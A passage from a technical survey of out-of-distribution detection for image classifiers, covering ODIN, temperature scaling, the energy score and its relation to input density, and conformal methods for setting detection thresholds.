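They reply that the choice of OOD images for tuning seems unimportant. For the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, six of the seven tuning sets gave identical results on every test set. The exception was LSUN patches, which is why the table above has two columns for ODIN. On shrunk Tiny ImageNet, tuning on LSUN patches raised the FPR95 from 7.5% to 14.9%, still far below MSP's 40.7%.

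This reply is fairly convincing for OOD sets like these, which are mostly far from CIFAR-10, but less so for near-OOD data. Liang and colleagues also trained networks on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as OOD data. The best temperature was then T = 1 for all three network designs. The full method lowered the DenseNet's FPR95 only from 84.1% to 81.1%, and that small gain came entirely from the input change. They give the example of an apple (ID) and a red pepper (OOD), which produced very similar logits, with close rivals to the top class in both cases, so the unevenness of the gaps couldn't help tell them apart.

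Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, removed the need for OOD data. They fixed T at 1000, since the gains had levelled off by then, and chose ε from six values using only ID images:

ε* = argmax_ε Σ_x S(x̃)

They chose the ε that most increased the total score of the ID validation images. They reasoned that a change that greatly raises ID scores should also separate them from OOD scores. This is plausible but not guaranteed, because the rule doesn't account for how much OOD scores rise.

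The results were mixed. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and shrunk Tiny ImageNet as the OOD data, this version had an FPR95 of 40.6%, compared with 77.7% for MSP and 57.4% for ODIN with OOD tuning in an earlier test. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, its FPR95 was 48.1%, slightly better than MSP's 52.6% but far worse than the 7.6% reported for the tuned version, and its AUROC was slightly below MSP's. The tuned and untuned versions ran on separately trained DenseNets, so the differences between them don't measure the effect of tuning alone. But they suggest that the original paper's large gain on CIFAR-10 doesn't carry over to every DenseNet.

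Hsu and colleagues also trained a classifier on photographs of 173 kinds of object. Their version of ODIN raised the AUROC from 78.8% to 96.4% when the OOD data were crude drawings of the same kinds of object, but lowered it from 75.1% to 69.9% when the OOD data were photographs of other objects. The second case is closer to detecting new classes, which is what most researchers in the field want to do. *Mining the Shadows* (2026) reports a benchmark on 200 ImageNet classes in which ODIN also did worse than MSP on near OOD data, with an average FPR95 of 66.76% against 54.82%.

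### Why the energy score does better at T = 1

High temperatures had worked well for ODIN, but when Liu and colleagues raised the energy score's temperature from T = 1 to T = 1000 on their CIFAR-10 WideResNet, FPR95 got worse. They therefore recommend T = 1, which also leaves no temperature to tune. This is still common practice. For example, *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) uses T = 1 for energy and T = 1000 for ODIN.

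Liu and colleagues explain the result by saying that a larger T makes the predictions more uniform and the energy scores therefore harder to tell apart. That can't be the whole explanation, because ODIN's class probabilities are just as uniform at T = 1000, yet its ranking often improves.

The high-temperature limits explain the difference better. As T rises, the energy score moves from roughly the largest logit towards the mean logit, and the mean logit is a poor guide to whether an input is ID. Since the training loss ignores the common level of the logits, training gives the network no direct reason to assign ID inputs a higher mean. The average logits that Liang, Hou and colleagues reported for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 illustrate this:

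| Average over images | CIFAR-10 (ID) | SVHN (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 9.02 | 5.51 |
| Mean logit | 0.79 | 1.31 |
| Largest minus mean | 8.23 | 4.20 |

The energy score approaches the value in the first row at low temperatures and the value in the second row, plus a constant, at high temperatures. The OOD images have slightly higher values in the second row, so at very high T the energy score would tend to rank them above the ID images. The softmax score at high T follows the third row, where the ID images have clearly higher values. Liu and colleagues tested a different network, but the same mechanism would explain their result.

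The table also suggests that energy at T = 1 and softmax at T = 1000 should often perform similarly, since they differ mainly by the mean logit, which may vary much less than the largest logit. On the WideResNet, the average FPR95 was 33.01% for energy, 35.71% for ODIN and 51.04% for MSP, although ODIN's figure includes the effect of its input change.

The sweep started at T = 1, so it didn't test lower temperatures. Lowering T further would gain little for a confident classifier with ten classes, because the energy score is already close to the largest logit. It could matter more with many classes and closely spaced logits. In the earlier CLIP example with 1,000 classes, the maximum logit did much better than energy, and lowering T far enough would make the energy score's result match the maximum logit's.

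### Calibration uses temperature for something else

"Temperature scaling" also refers to a way of calibrating a classifier. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of its predictions with 80% confidence are correct. One usually fits a single T by minimising the cross-entropy loss of the scaled probabilities on labelled ID data that the network hasn't trained on. *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026) does this for medical images.

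A temperature that works well for detection can leave a model badly calibrated. Liang and colleagues' DenseNet classifies about 95% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but at T = 1000 its confidence in every prediction would be barely above 10%. ODIN can still detect with these scores because it uses only their ranking, but they would be useless for judging how far to trust a prediction.

Conversely, calibrating T doesn't necessarily improve detection. The fitting procedure uses no OOD data and doesn't optimize the ranking, although the ranking can change when there are three or more classes. For this reason, *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* reports results with and without scaling. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* (2024) found that calibrating MSP this way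 improved AUROC by at most 1% in its experiments. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) instead added a calibration term to the training loss, which improved calibration on ID data but not OOD detection.

Calibration on ID data may not hold when the data changes. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) tested language models on multiple-choice questions after fitting T on a different kind of data. For a LLaMA model, the calibration error (the average difference between confidence and accuracy) rose from 0.178 to 0.251.

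The shared name can confuse readers of benchmark tables. Zhang and colleagues list the calibrated version of MSP as "TempScale", separately from MSP and ODIN. A weak result for TempScale is therefore little evidence of how well the softmax score works at T = 1000.

### A different temperature for each input

Some newer methods compute a temperature T(x) for each input instead of using a single T for all inputs. This can change the ranking of inputs even with two classes. T(x) can also depend on information that the logits lack.

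Hsu and colleagues made the temperature part of the network. Each logit is a ratio,

f_i(x) = h_i(x) / g(x)

where g(x) is a learned number between 0 and 1 that acts as the temperature. The network learns h_i and g together from ID data with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The idea comes from conditional probability: the chance that an input belongs to a class, given that it is ID, equals the chance that it is ID and in that class, divided by the chance that it is ID. If these are 0.09 and 0.1 for some strange input, the ratio is 0.9, and a classifier that reports only the ratio looks confident. Hsu and colleagues hoped that h_i and g would behave like the two parts of the fraction, and they used the largest h_i as the score.

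For the CIFAR-10 DenseNet and patches from Tiny ImageNet, their preferred version had an FPR95 of 6.6%, against 50.0% for MSP. The learned temperature doesn't account for all of this improvement, since this version also computes h_i by cosine similarity instead of the usual linear layer. It also requires training a new network, so it is no longer a post-hoc score. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 77.0% to 75.9%.

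LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy*, put a learned temperature into the energy score. They found that they had to drop the factor T in front of the logarithm:

score(x) = log Σ_j exp(f_j(x)/T(x))

That factor would not change the ranking if T were fixed, but it can make ID and OOD inputs harder to separate when T varies between inputs. Suppose an ID input has logits (0.9, 0.1, 0) and T(x) = 0.1, and an OOD input has logits (0.5, 0.3, 0.1) and T(x) = 0.5. Their scores are 0.90 and 0.88 with the factor, and 9.0 and 1.8 without it. The OOD input's higher temperature lowers the logarithm, but multiplying by T(x) cancels most of that effect. LeVine and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 31.1% over four OOD sets with CIFAR-100 as the ID data, compared with 70.5% for the ordinary energy score and 47.0%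 for the method of Hsu and colleagues.

Other methods don't change the trained network. Adaptive Temperature Scaling, which Krumpl and others proposed in 2024, compares an input's activations in several layers with their distributions on the training data. According to *AdaSCALE* (2025), Adaptive Temperature Scaling needs the whole training set to estimate these distributions reliably.

Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic (2024), in *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, avoid this by using only the input's own activations in the layer before the logits. They divide the sum of all these activations by the sum of the largest 5%, square the result to get a multiplier, and multiply every logit by it before computing the energy score at T = 1. This is the same as setting the temperature to one over the multiplier, again without the factor in front. The multiplier tends to be larger for ID inputs.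 For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K, the average FPR95 over four OOD sets fell from 58.41% with ordinary energy to 19.92%. In a separate test on near OOD data, it fell only from 68.56% to 59.26%.

When the multiplier is large, this score is approximately the multiplier times the largest logit. Its advantage over ordinary energy therefore comes mainly from a second signal, the pattern of activations, which can't be recovered from the logits by choosing a fixed temperature. Temperature is a convenient way to combine this signal with the logits.

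## Does the energy score measure how probable an input is?

The energy score doesn't, in general, measure how probable an input is. Liu and colleagues recommend it partly because they think it follows the log density of the ID data. This density is high where ID inputs are common and low where they are rare, so a threshold on a score that followed it would reject the rarest inputs. But ordinary classifier training doesn't make the energy score follow the density, and in a simple example the two rank all inputs in opposite orders. The energy score still often detects OOD images better than MSP does, so its success needs another explanation.

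### From logits to a density

The argument builds on the earlier reading of −f_y(x) as the energy of pairing input x with class y. In physics, the Gibbs distribution gives states with lower energy a higher probability. For pairs of inputs and classes, it is

p_θ(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)/T) / Z

where θ stands for the network's weights and Z is a constant that makes the total probability 1. Summing over the classes and taking the logarithm gives

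log p_θ(x) = Energy_T(x)/T − log Z

Z is the same for every input, so ranking inputs doesn't require computing it. The original version of Liu and colleagues' paper concludes from this equation that energy is "linearly aligned with the log likelihood function". *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) gives essentially the same derivation.

The algebra is correct, but the network's logits define the density p_θ, which need not resemble the density of the ID data. The equation holds even for an untrained network with random weights. The argument therefore also requires that training bring p_θ close to the density of P_ID.

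A later version of the paper omits the equation and argues from the gradient of the training loss instead, but it still concludes that energy scores are "provably aligned with the density of inputs".

### What training does to the energy score

At T = 1, the cross-entropy loss for an input x with correct class y is the difference between two familiar quantities:

−log p_y(x) = Energy_1(x) − f_y(x)

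Minimising the loss pushes the correct logit up and the energy score down. Liu and colleagues argue that the first effect is stronger on in-distribution data. The gradient raises the correct logit and lowers the others, and the energy score is close to the largest logit, which is usually the correct one. The energy score should therefore rise on the training data.

One can check this by treating the logits as free to move. The derivative of the loss with respect to f_i is p_i − 1 for the correct class and p_i for every other class. A small gradient step of size η then changes the energy score by about

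η (p_y − Σ_i p_i²)

For the logits 2, 1 and 0, the class probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the sum of their squares is 0.51. If the first class is correct, the energy score rises by about 0.15η. If the third class is correct, it falls by 0.42η. Whenever the correct class has the highest probability, the score rises or stays the same. Since a trained network classifies most of its training examples correctly, the gradient argument is a reason to expect high energy scores on ID data.

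It doesn't show that the scores follow the density. The loss's derivatives with respect to the K logits add up to (Σ_i p_i) − 1 = 0, so the step doesn't change the mean logit. The energy score rises only because the correct logit moves further above that mean. By the shift property, adding any function c(x) to all the logits doesn't change the loss on any input, but it changes log p_θ(x) by c(x), up to a constant. Networks with identical losses can therefore define completely different densities.

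A density also has to integrate to 1, so raising it in one place means lowering it somewhere else. Cross-entropy training doesn't impose this constraint on the energy score. The same weights compute the logits for ID and OOD inputs, so a step that raises the energy score of a training image can raise it for OOD images too.

Because the loss doesn't determine the mean logit, in practice it depends on the architecture, the initialisation and the regularisation, none of which is designed to make it track the density of the inputs. Most classifiers end in a linear layer, f_i(x) = w_i · z(x) + b_i, where z(x) is the feature vector from the previous layer. The gradient for each weight vector w_i is z(x) times the derivative for f_i. Since these derivatives sum to zero, the gradients for the K weight vectors do too, and plain gradient descent leaves the sum of the weight vectors at its random starting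 value. Weight decay, a common regulariser that shrinks all weights a little at each step, pulls that sum towards zero. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the update of each weight separately, don't follow this pattern exactly.

If the weight vectors and the biases both sum to zero, the mean logit is zero for every input, and

Energy_1(x) = −(1/K) Σ_j log p_j(x)

The energy score then depends only on the class probabilities, which describe how likely each class is given the input, but not how likely the input is. Real networks may not reach a mean logit of exactly zero. In the ResNet-50 that Liang, Hou and colleagues studied, the mean logit averaged above zero on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

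### An example with two classes

Suppose each input is a single number x from one of two equally common classes. The first class follows N(−1, 1), a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1, and the second follows N(1, 1). The logits −x and x give exactly the right class probabilities, so no other classifier has a lower expected loss. The energy score at T = 1 is log(exp(−x) + exp(x)).

| x | Energy score | MSP | Density of ID data |
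|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.242 |
| 1 | 1.13 | 0.88 | 0.226 |
| 10 | 10.0 | nearly 1 | about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

The input 10 is nine standard deviations from the nearer class mean, so it would practically never occur in ID data. Yet it gets the highest energy score and the highest MSP of the three. As x moves away from 0 in either direction, both scores rise and the density falls, so both scores rank all inputs in the reverse order of their density.

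The exact log density is

log p(x) = Energy_1(x) − x²/2 − constant

The missing term, −x²/2, is the same for both classes, so it cancels in the softmax and does not affect classification. Adding it to both logits would turn the energy score into the log density, up to a constant, without changing the loss.

Other logits with the same loss can make the energy score a worse measure of density. The logits 0 and 2x give the same class probabilities as −x and x, but their energy score is 20 at x = 10 and almost 0 at x = −10, although both inputs have the same density. Weight decay penalises this pair more than −x and x because the weights 0 and 2 have a larger sum of squares than −1 and 1. It doesn't add the missing term, which linear logits couldn't represent anyway.

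The energy score seems to track density better for some inputs when the class means are further apart. If the means are −5 and 5, the logits −5x and 5x are optimal, and the energy scores at 0, 5 and 10 are 0.69, 25 and 50. The inputs 0 and 10 are both very improbable, with densities of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ and 0.7 × 10⁻⁶. The energy score correctly ranks 0, which lies between the classes, below a typical input such as 5, but it wrongly ranks 10 highest. Such a score can do well in tests if most OOD inputs give weak evidence for every class, even though it doesn't measure density.

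Morteza and Li (2021) make the same argument in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* for any number of Gaussian classes in any number of dimensions, as long as the classes are equally common and have the same covariance. Linear logits can again give the optimal class probabilities, but the energy score computed from them lacks the quadratic term that the classes' log densities share.

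### Far from the training data

Many neural networks behave like this example far from their training data. A ReLU network uses the function max(0, t) between its linear layers. It divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, consider what happens when one multiplies an input x by a growing number α. The points αx form a ray, a straight line going out from the origin. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can't return to it. Because there are only finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stay in one of them. From then on,

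f_i(αx) = α s_i + a_i

where s_i is the slope of logit i along the ray and a_i is a constant. If one slope is larger than all the others, the gaps below that logit grow in proportion to α and MSP tends to 1. Hein and colleagues prove that this happens for almost every x, provided that no two logits have identical linear parts in any region. They consider this condition very weak for normally trained networks. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature makes the gaps grow more slowly but doesn't stop them growing, so the temperature-scaled softmax score tends to 1 too.

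They conclude that techniques based on the classifier's output can't identify these inputs as OOD. That is true of scores computed from the class probabilities, but the energy score can behave differently because it also depends on the common level of the logits. Far out on a ray, it changes at the rate of the largest slope:

- If the largest slope is positive, the energy score grows without limit, and the detector accepts the far-away input.
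- If it is negative, the energy score falls without limit, and the detector eventually rejects the input.
- If it is zero, the score levels off.

When the mean logit is zero for every input, the slopes add up to zero. The largest slope is therefore positive unless all of them are zero, so the energy score fails on almost every ray, just as MSP does. For example, with the classes N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1), the largest slope is 1 in both directions.

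A ReLU network could avoid this because it can compute |x|. It could use the logits −x − 2|x| and x − 2|x| for the same two classes. The largest slope would then be −1 in both directions, and the energy score would rank inputs by density. The class probabilities and the cross-entropy loss would stay the same, so cross-entropy training does not favor either solution.

The density argument also requires the constant Z to be finite. In *Energy-based Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks*, Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and Günnemann (2024) prove that Z is infinite for any linear last layer when the energy score is treated as a log density over all possible feature vectors, so no such density exists. In the two-class example, the area under exp(−x) + exp(x) is infinite.

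These results assume that inputs or features can be arbitrarily large. Hein and colleagues point out that image pixels lie between 0 and 1, so their theorem doesn't directly apply to images. Z is also finite over a bounded set of inputs. The results rule out any general claim that the scores are low wherever training data are absent, but finding out how often the scores are wrong on real OOD images requires testing.

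### Adding the missing information

To make an energy score follow the density, one has to use information about how the inputs or features are distributed. Morteza and Li do this with a score they call GEM. They take the features h(x) from the layer before the logits, compute the average feature vector u_j of each class on the training data, and estimate one covariance matrix C for all classes. The score is

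GEM(x) = log Σ_j exp(−½ (h(x) − u_j)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h(x) − u_j))

This has the same form as the energy score at T = 1, but squared Mahalanobis distances to the class averages replace the logits. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from an average relative to the spread of the data. In the two-class example, GEM includes the missing −x²/2.

If the features of each class are Gaussian, with a shared covariance and equally common classes, GEM equals the log density of the features plus a constant. Morteza and Li prove that a threshold on GEM gives the same decisions as a corresponding threshold on the density. If some classes are more common than others, one can weight the terms by class frequency. The guarantee applies only to features, so an OOD image whose features resemble those of in-distribution images will still be classified as in-distribution.

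A second theorem gives an upper bound on the average of exp(GEM(x)) over OOD inputs that are also Gaussian, with the same covariance as the ID classes. The bound tends to zero as the OOD mean gets farther from the class means, but in many dimensions the distance has to be very large before the bound is useful. With 512 features, a typical Gaussian point lies about 22.6 standard deviations from its own mean, and the bound stays close to its trivial maximum until the OOD mean is roughly twice that far from the class means. The theorem also doesn't directly bound FPR95 or AUROC, because it only covers the average score.

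Morteza and Li tested GEM on six OOD sets, using WideResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, average FPR95 was 57.03% for GEM and 73.60% for energy. With CIFAR-10, GEM's FPR95 was worse than energy's (37.21% against 33.01%), but its AUROC was better (93.23% against 91.88%). An older score that uses only the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average had almost the same FPR95 as GEM, 57.01% on CIFAR-100 and 36.96% on CIFAR-10. That score doesn't exactly follow the density even when the Gaussian assumption holds, so most of GEM's improvement over energy on CIFAR-100 seems to come from measuring distances between features rather than from matching the density exactly.

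Fuchsgruber and colleagues add a multiple of a Gaussian log-density to each logit. Far from the training data, the Gaussian term falls with the square of the distance while a logit can rise only linearly, so the sum must eventually fall. They prove that this makes Z finite and that the density approaches zero far from the data, however small the multiple is. *Energy Correction Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) starts from Gaussian densities for the classes and trains a second energy function to correct them, which relaxes the assumption that the features are Gaussian.

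### Training the classifier to model density

Another option is to include the density in the training objective. Grathwohl and colleagues do this in their joint energy model, JEM, which maximises

log p_θ(x, y) = log p_θ(y | x) + log p_θ(x)

The first term is the usual classification objective. The second depends on the common level of the logits, so adding c(x) to all of them now changes the loss. Training on this second term raises the energy score of training images and lowers that of images drawn from the model's own density p_θ. The sampler that draws these images usually starts from an earlier generated image and sometimes from random noise. It then changes the pixels in 20 small steps that tend to raise the energy score, with some noise added at each step.

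This is much harder than ordinary training. JEM took about 36 hours on one GPU, and training regularly diverged and had to be restarted with different settings. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.9%, against 95.8% for a standard Wide ResNet, although most of that gap came from removing batch normalisation, a common training aid. *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (Sustek, 2023) attributes the instability to poor generated samples, which unbalance the two parts of the gradient, and proposes a way to rebalance them. Researchers still use these models, and *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) builds on the same interpretation of the logits.

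If the energy score worked because it approximates the log density, one would expect it to work better in JEM than in an ordinary classifier. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the AUROC values were:

| Network and score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEM, log p_θ(x) | 67% | 67% | 75% |
| JEM, MSP | 89% | 87% | 79% |
| Ordinary WideResNet, energy | 91% | 87% | 78% |

The first two rows come from Grathwohl and colleagues and the last from Liu and colleagues, so the networks differ in more than their training objective. But the ordinary network's energy score did better on all three sets than the log density of the model trained to estimate density. A reviewer of Liu and colleagues' paper asked about this, since the energy score and the log density differ only by a constant for any given network.

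One explanation may be that JEM's density isn't very accurate, because its training relies on approximate samples. Another may be that density is a poor guide to whether an image is OOD. Grathwohl and colleagues also tested Glow, a generative model whose density can be computed exactly. After training on CIFAR-10, Glow almost always gave SVHN images higher densities than CIFAR-10 images, for an AUROC of 5%. Grathwohl and colleagues suggest that an image can have a high density and still be an unlikely sample if nearby images have very low densities. Under either explanation, the ordinary energy score's good results are not evidence that it measures density.

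### How the energy score does on six OOD sets

Liu and colleagues tested the energy score on a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with Textures, SVHN, scenes from Places365, two versions of LSUN and iSUN as the OOD data:

| OOD set | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, energy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 59.28% | 52.79% | 88.50% | 85.22% |
| SVHN | 48.49% | 35.59% | 91.89% | 90.96% |
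| Places365 | 59.48% | 40.14% | 88.20% | 89.89% |
| LSUN, patches | 30.80% | 8.26% | 95.65% | 98.35% |
| LSUN, shrunk | 52.15% | 27.58% | 91.37% | 94.24% |
| iSUN | 56.03% | 33.68% | 89.83% | 92.62% |
| Average | 51.04% | 33.01% | 90.90% | 91.88% |

The energy score had a lower FPR95 than MSP on every set, reducing the average by 18 percentage points. Average AUROC rose by only about one point, and it fell on Textures and SVHN. Energy therefore mainly helped with the lowest-scoring ID images, which determine FPR95, and improved the overall ranking much less. This could be because many of those images resemble two classes at once, since a second high logit lowers MSP but raises the energy score. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

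The gains varied with the ID data. With SVHN, average FPR95 fell from 22.52% to 13.83%. With CIFAR-100, the average fell only from 80.41% to 73.60%, and FPR95 rose slightly when SVHN images were the OOD data, from 84.59% to 85.82%. All these experiments used the same network design, so they are weak evidence about other designs.

When CIFAR-10 was the ID data, the Mahalanobis score did far better than energy on Textures (FPR95 of 15.00%) but far worse on Places365 (68.57%). The features evidently contain information about textures that the logits lack. *CORE* (2026) explains that the logits depend only on the part of the features that lines up with the classifier's weights, so scores computed from them can't detect anything unusual in the rest. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) shows that at T = 1, the energy scores of two inputs can differ by no more than the distance between their logit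 vectors. A large difference in features therefore has little effect on the score if the last layer turns it into a small difference in logits.

### What the energy score responds to

In trained networks, the energy score mostly reflects the largest logit. *Anti-Coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Kim, Yoon and Jin, 2026) measured the ratio of the largest logit to the energy score for several networks with ImageNet as the ID data. For a ResNet-50, the ratio averaged 97.6% on ID images and 92.3% on OOD images. For ConvNeXt-B, a newer design, the averages were 94.3% and 87.9%.

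These percentages depend on an arbitrary offset in the logits. Adding 100 to every logit would bring them all close to 100% without changing any prediction or the ranking of inputs by energy score. But with 1,000 classes at T = 1, the energy score exceeds the largest logit by at most 6.9. If a network's largest logit varies by much more than that between inputs, it still accounts for most of the variation in the energy score.

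The largest logit is a weighted sum of the features plus a bias, and it measures how strongly the features support the predicted class. Kim and colleagues separate the features that raise this logit from those that lower it. The features that lower it tend to make up a larger share for OOD images, which suggests that the features of these images fit the predicted class less consistently. The energy score can detect OOD images because they often provide weaker evidence for any known class. It fails when they provide strong evidence for one, even if such images are rare in the ID data.

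### Fine-tuning the energy score with outliers

Liu and colleagues also propose training the network to separate the energy scores directly. They take a trained classifier and continue training it on ID images together with outliers, images from outside the ID classes. To the cross-entropy loss they add 0.1 times an energy loss. With the sign that makes higher scores more ID-like, the energy loss is

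mean over ID images of max(0, −m_in − Energy(x))² + mean over outliers of max(0, Energy(x) + m_out)²

The first term penalises ID images that score below −m_in, and the second penalises outliers that score above −m_out. To create a gap between the two groups, −m_in has to be higher than −m_out.

The paper's main text lists −3, −5 and −7 as candidates for m_in and −15, −19, −23 and −27 for m_out. This puts m_in above m_out, but the loss needs m_in below m_out to separate ID images from outliers. With m_in = −5 and m_out = −23, for example, the loss would be zero if every ID image and every outlier scored 11. Appendix B gives the best values as m_in = −23 and m_out = −5 for CIFAR-10, and −27 and −5 for CIFAR-100. These are in the right order, so the main text has almost certainly swapped the two ranges. With the CIFAR-10 values, training pushes the scores of ID images above 23 and those of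 outliers below 5.

The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection from the web, after Liu and colleagues had removed the images that also appear in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Fine-tuning took about six minutes on one GPU. They compared it with outlier exposure, which instead trains the network to give outliers equal class probabilities:

| ID data | Method | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC | Classification error |
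|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Energy, no fine-tuning | 33.01% | 91.88% | 5.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 8.53% | 98.30% | 5.32% |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy fine-tuning | 3.32% | 98.92% | 4.87% |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy, no fine-tuning | 73.60% | 79.56% | 24.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 58.10% | 85.19% | 24.30% |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy fine-tuning | 47.55% | 88.46% | 24.58% |

On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning reduced average FPR95 by a factor of ten without hurting classification. The CIFAR-100 results were more uneven. FPR95 on SVHN fell from 85.82% to 28.97%, but it was still 64.83% on the shrunken LSUN images, compared with 21.23% for the Mahalanobis score, which didn't use any outliers.

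Fine-tuning sets the energy level, which ordinary training does not determine. Liu and colleagues first tried a loss with a single margin for the difference between ID and outlier energies. The difference could be stable, but the energies kept drifting, so they used two separate margins. Such drift is expected if cross-entropy does not affect the common level of the logits.

The fine-tuned score still isn't a log density. Once an ID image scores above 23, the energy loss no longer depends on its score, so the loss doesn't push common images to score higher than rare ones above that threshold. Fine-tuning trains the network to separate ID images from the chosen outliers, and it constrains the scores of other kinds of images only to the extent that this distinction generalizes to them.

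The right margins also depend on the network, since energy scores have no standard scale. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* therefore sets new margins for its plant disease experiments instead of reusing Liu and colleagues' values. It derives both from the energies that its classifier gives to ID and OOD validation images before fine-tuning.

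## How is the threshold set, and what does it guarantee?

People usually set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs. This limits how many ID inputs the detector wrongly flags as OOD, but not how many OOD inputs it misses.

### From a score to a decision

Combining the two-way detector with the original network gives a classifier with K + 1 possible outputs:

- If S(x) ≥ λ, output the class with the largest logit.
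- If S(x) < λ, output "OOD".

With T = 1 and a threshold of λ = 5, the earlier input A, whose logits are (8, 2, 2), has an energy score of 8.005, so the output is the first class. B, whose logits are (4, −4, −4), has a score of 4.001, so the output is "OOD", even though the softmax gives B's top class a probability of 0.9993.

The detector can replace a correct class with "OOD", but it never changes one class into another. If a network classifies 95% of ID inputs correctly and the detector flags 5% of all ID inputs, between 90% and 95% still get the right class, depending on how many of the flagged inputs the network misclassified.

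### Setting λ from ID data

The usual procedure needs no OOD examples. It sets λ to the 5th percentile of the scores of ID inputs held out from training. Liu and colleagues also choose their energy threshold from ID data alone.

A threshold set on the training data instead can flag far more ID inputs than intended. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested 96 combinations of networks and datasets with a score based on distances to stored ID examples. Thresholds meant to flag 10% of ID inputs flagged 19.4% of the ID test inputs when set on training data and 10.0% when set on held-out test data.

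Applying a strictly increasing function h to every score S(x) moves a percentile threshold from λ to h(λ), so every decision and the AUROC stay the same.

The change does matter if λ stays fixed. With two classes, raising T from 1 to 1000 leaves the ranking by softmax score unchanged, but a gap of 4 between the logits now gives a score of 0.501 instead of 0.982. A detector with λ fixed at 0.9 accepts this input at T = 1 and rejects it at T = 1000, along with practically everything else. Energy thresholds have a similar problem, because adding 10 to every logit raises all energy scores by 10, so a detector with the old λ could accept nearly everything. Ordinary training doesn't determine the common level of the logits, so one has to recompute λ after retraining a network, even if its accuracy hasn't changed.

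Rounding can also change how many inputs a detector flags. Suppose half-precision arithmetic rounds the MSP of more than 95% of the held-out inputs to exactly 1. The 5th percentile, and so λ, is then 1. A detector that flags only scores below λ flags fewer than 5% of the held-out inputs. If it also flags scores equal to λ, as the detectors of Liu et al. and Liang et al. do, it flags every input.

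### A guarantee on false alarms

The 5th percentile of a sample only estimates the 5th percentile of all ID scores. A small adjustment gives a guarantee that holds for any sample size. With n held-out ID scores and an allowed false alarm rate α, let

k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. Set λ to the k-th smallest held-out score, and flag a new input if its score is strictly below λ. For n = 999 and α = 0.05, k is 50.

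The guarantee requires the held-out inputs and the new ID input to be exchangeable, which means that their joint distribution doesn't depend on their order. Independent draws from P_ID satisfy this condition. One also has to fix the network, the score and its temperature without looking at the held-out scores. The proof then takes three steps:

1. If no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1 among all n + 1 scores.
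2. It lies below the k-th smallest held-out score exactly when its rank is at most k.
3. The probability of this is k/(n + 1), which is at most α.

In the example, the probability is 50/1000, or 5%. Tied scores can only lower it, because the detector flags only scores strictly below λ. With fewer than 19 held-out inputs and α = 0.05, k is 0, so the detector can't flag anything.

This rule is an example of conformal prediction, a family of methods that get statistical guarantees by ranking a new score among held-out ones. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, express the rank as a p-value:

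p(x) = (1 + number of held-out scores ≤ S(x)) / (n + 1)

For an ID input and any t between 0 and 1, the probability that p(x) ≤ t is at most t. Flagging inputs with p(x) ≤ α gives the same decisions as the threshold above. If 12 of the 999 held-out scores are no higher than the new one, the p-value is 0.013 and the detector flags the input.

P-values put MSP and energy on a common scale, but a p-value isn't the probability that an input is ID. A p-value near 0 is evidence against the input being ID, but a large one isn't evidence for it (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022, *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*).

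The 5% is also an average over all the held-out sets a user might have drawn, but a user normally has just one. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, explain that when the scores are continuous, the actual false alarm rate varies across held-out sets according to a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. For n = 999 and k = 50, its mean is 5% and its standard deviation is about 0.7 percentage points. Roughly 95% of held-out sets give a rate between 3.7% and 6.4%, and almost half give a rate above 5%. Novello and colleagues checked the formula on 53 held-out sets of 10,000 images each, taken from the more than 530,000 spare images in SVHN, and the false alarm rates varied much as predicted.

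A user who wants more certainty can choose a lower threshold. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) searches for a threshold that keeps the false alarm rate at or below α with probability at least 1 − δ. For n = 999, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the Beta distribution gives k = 41 instead of 50. The average false alarm rate then falls to 4.1%, and the detector catches somewhat fewer OOD inputs.

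### Why nothing similar limits missed OOD inputs

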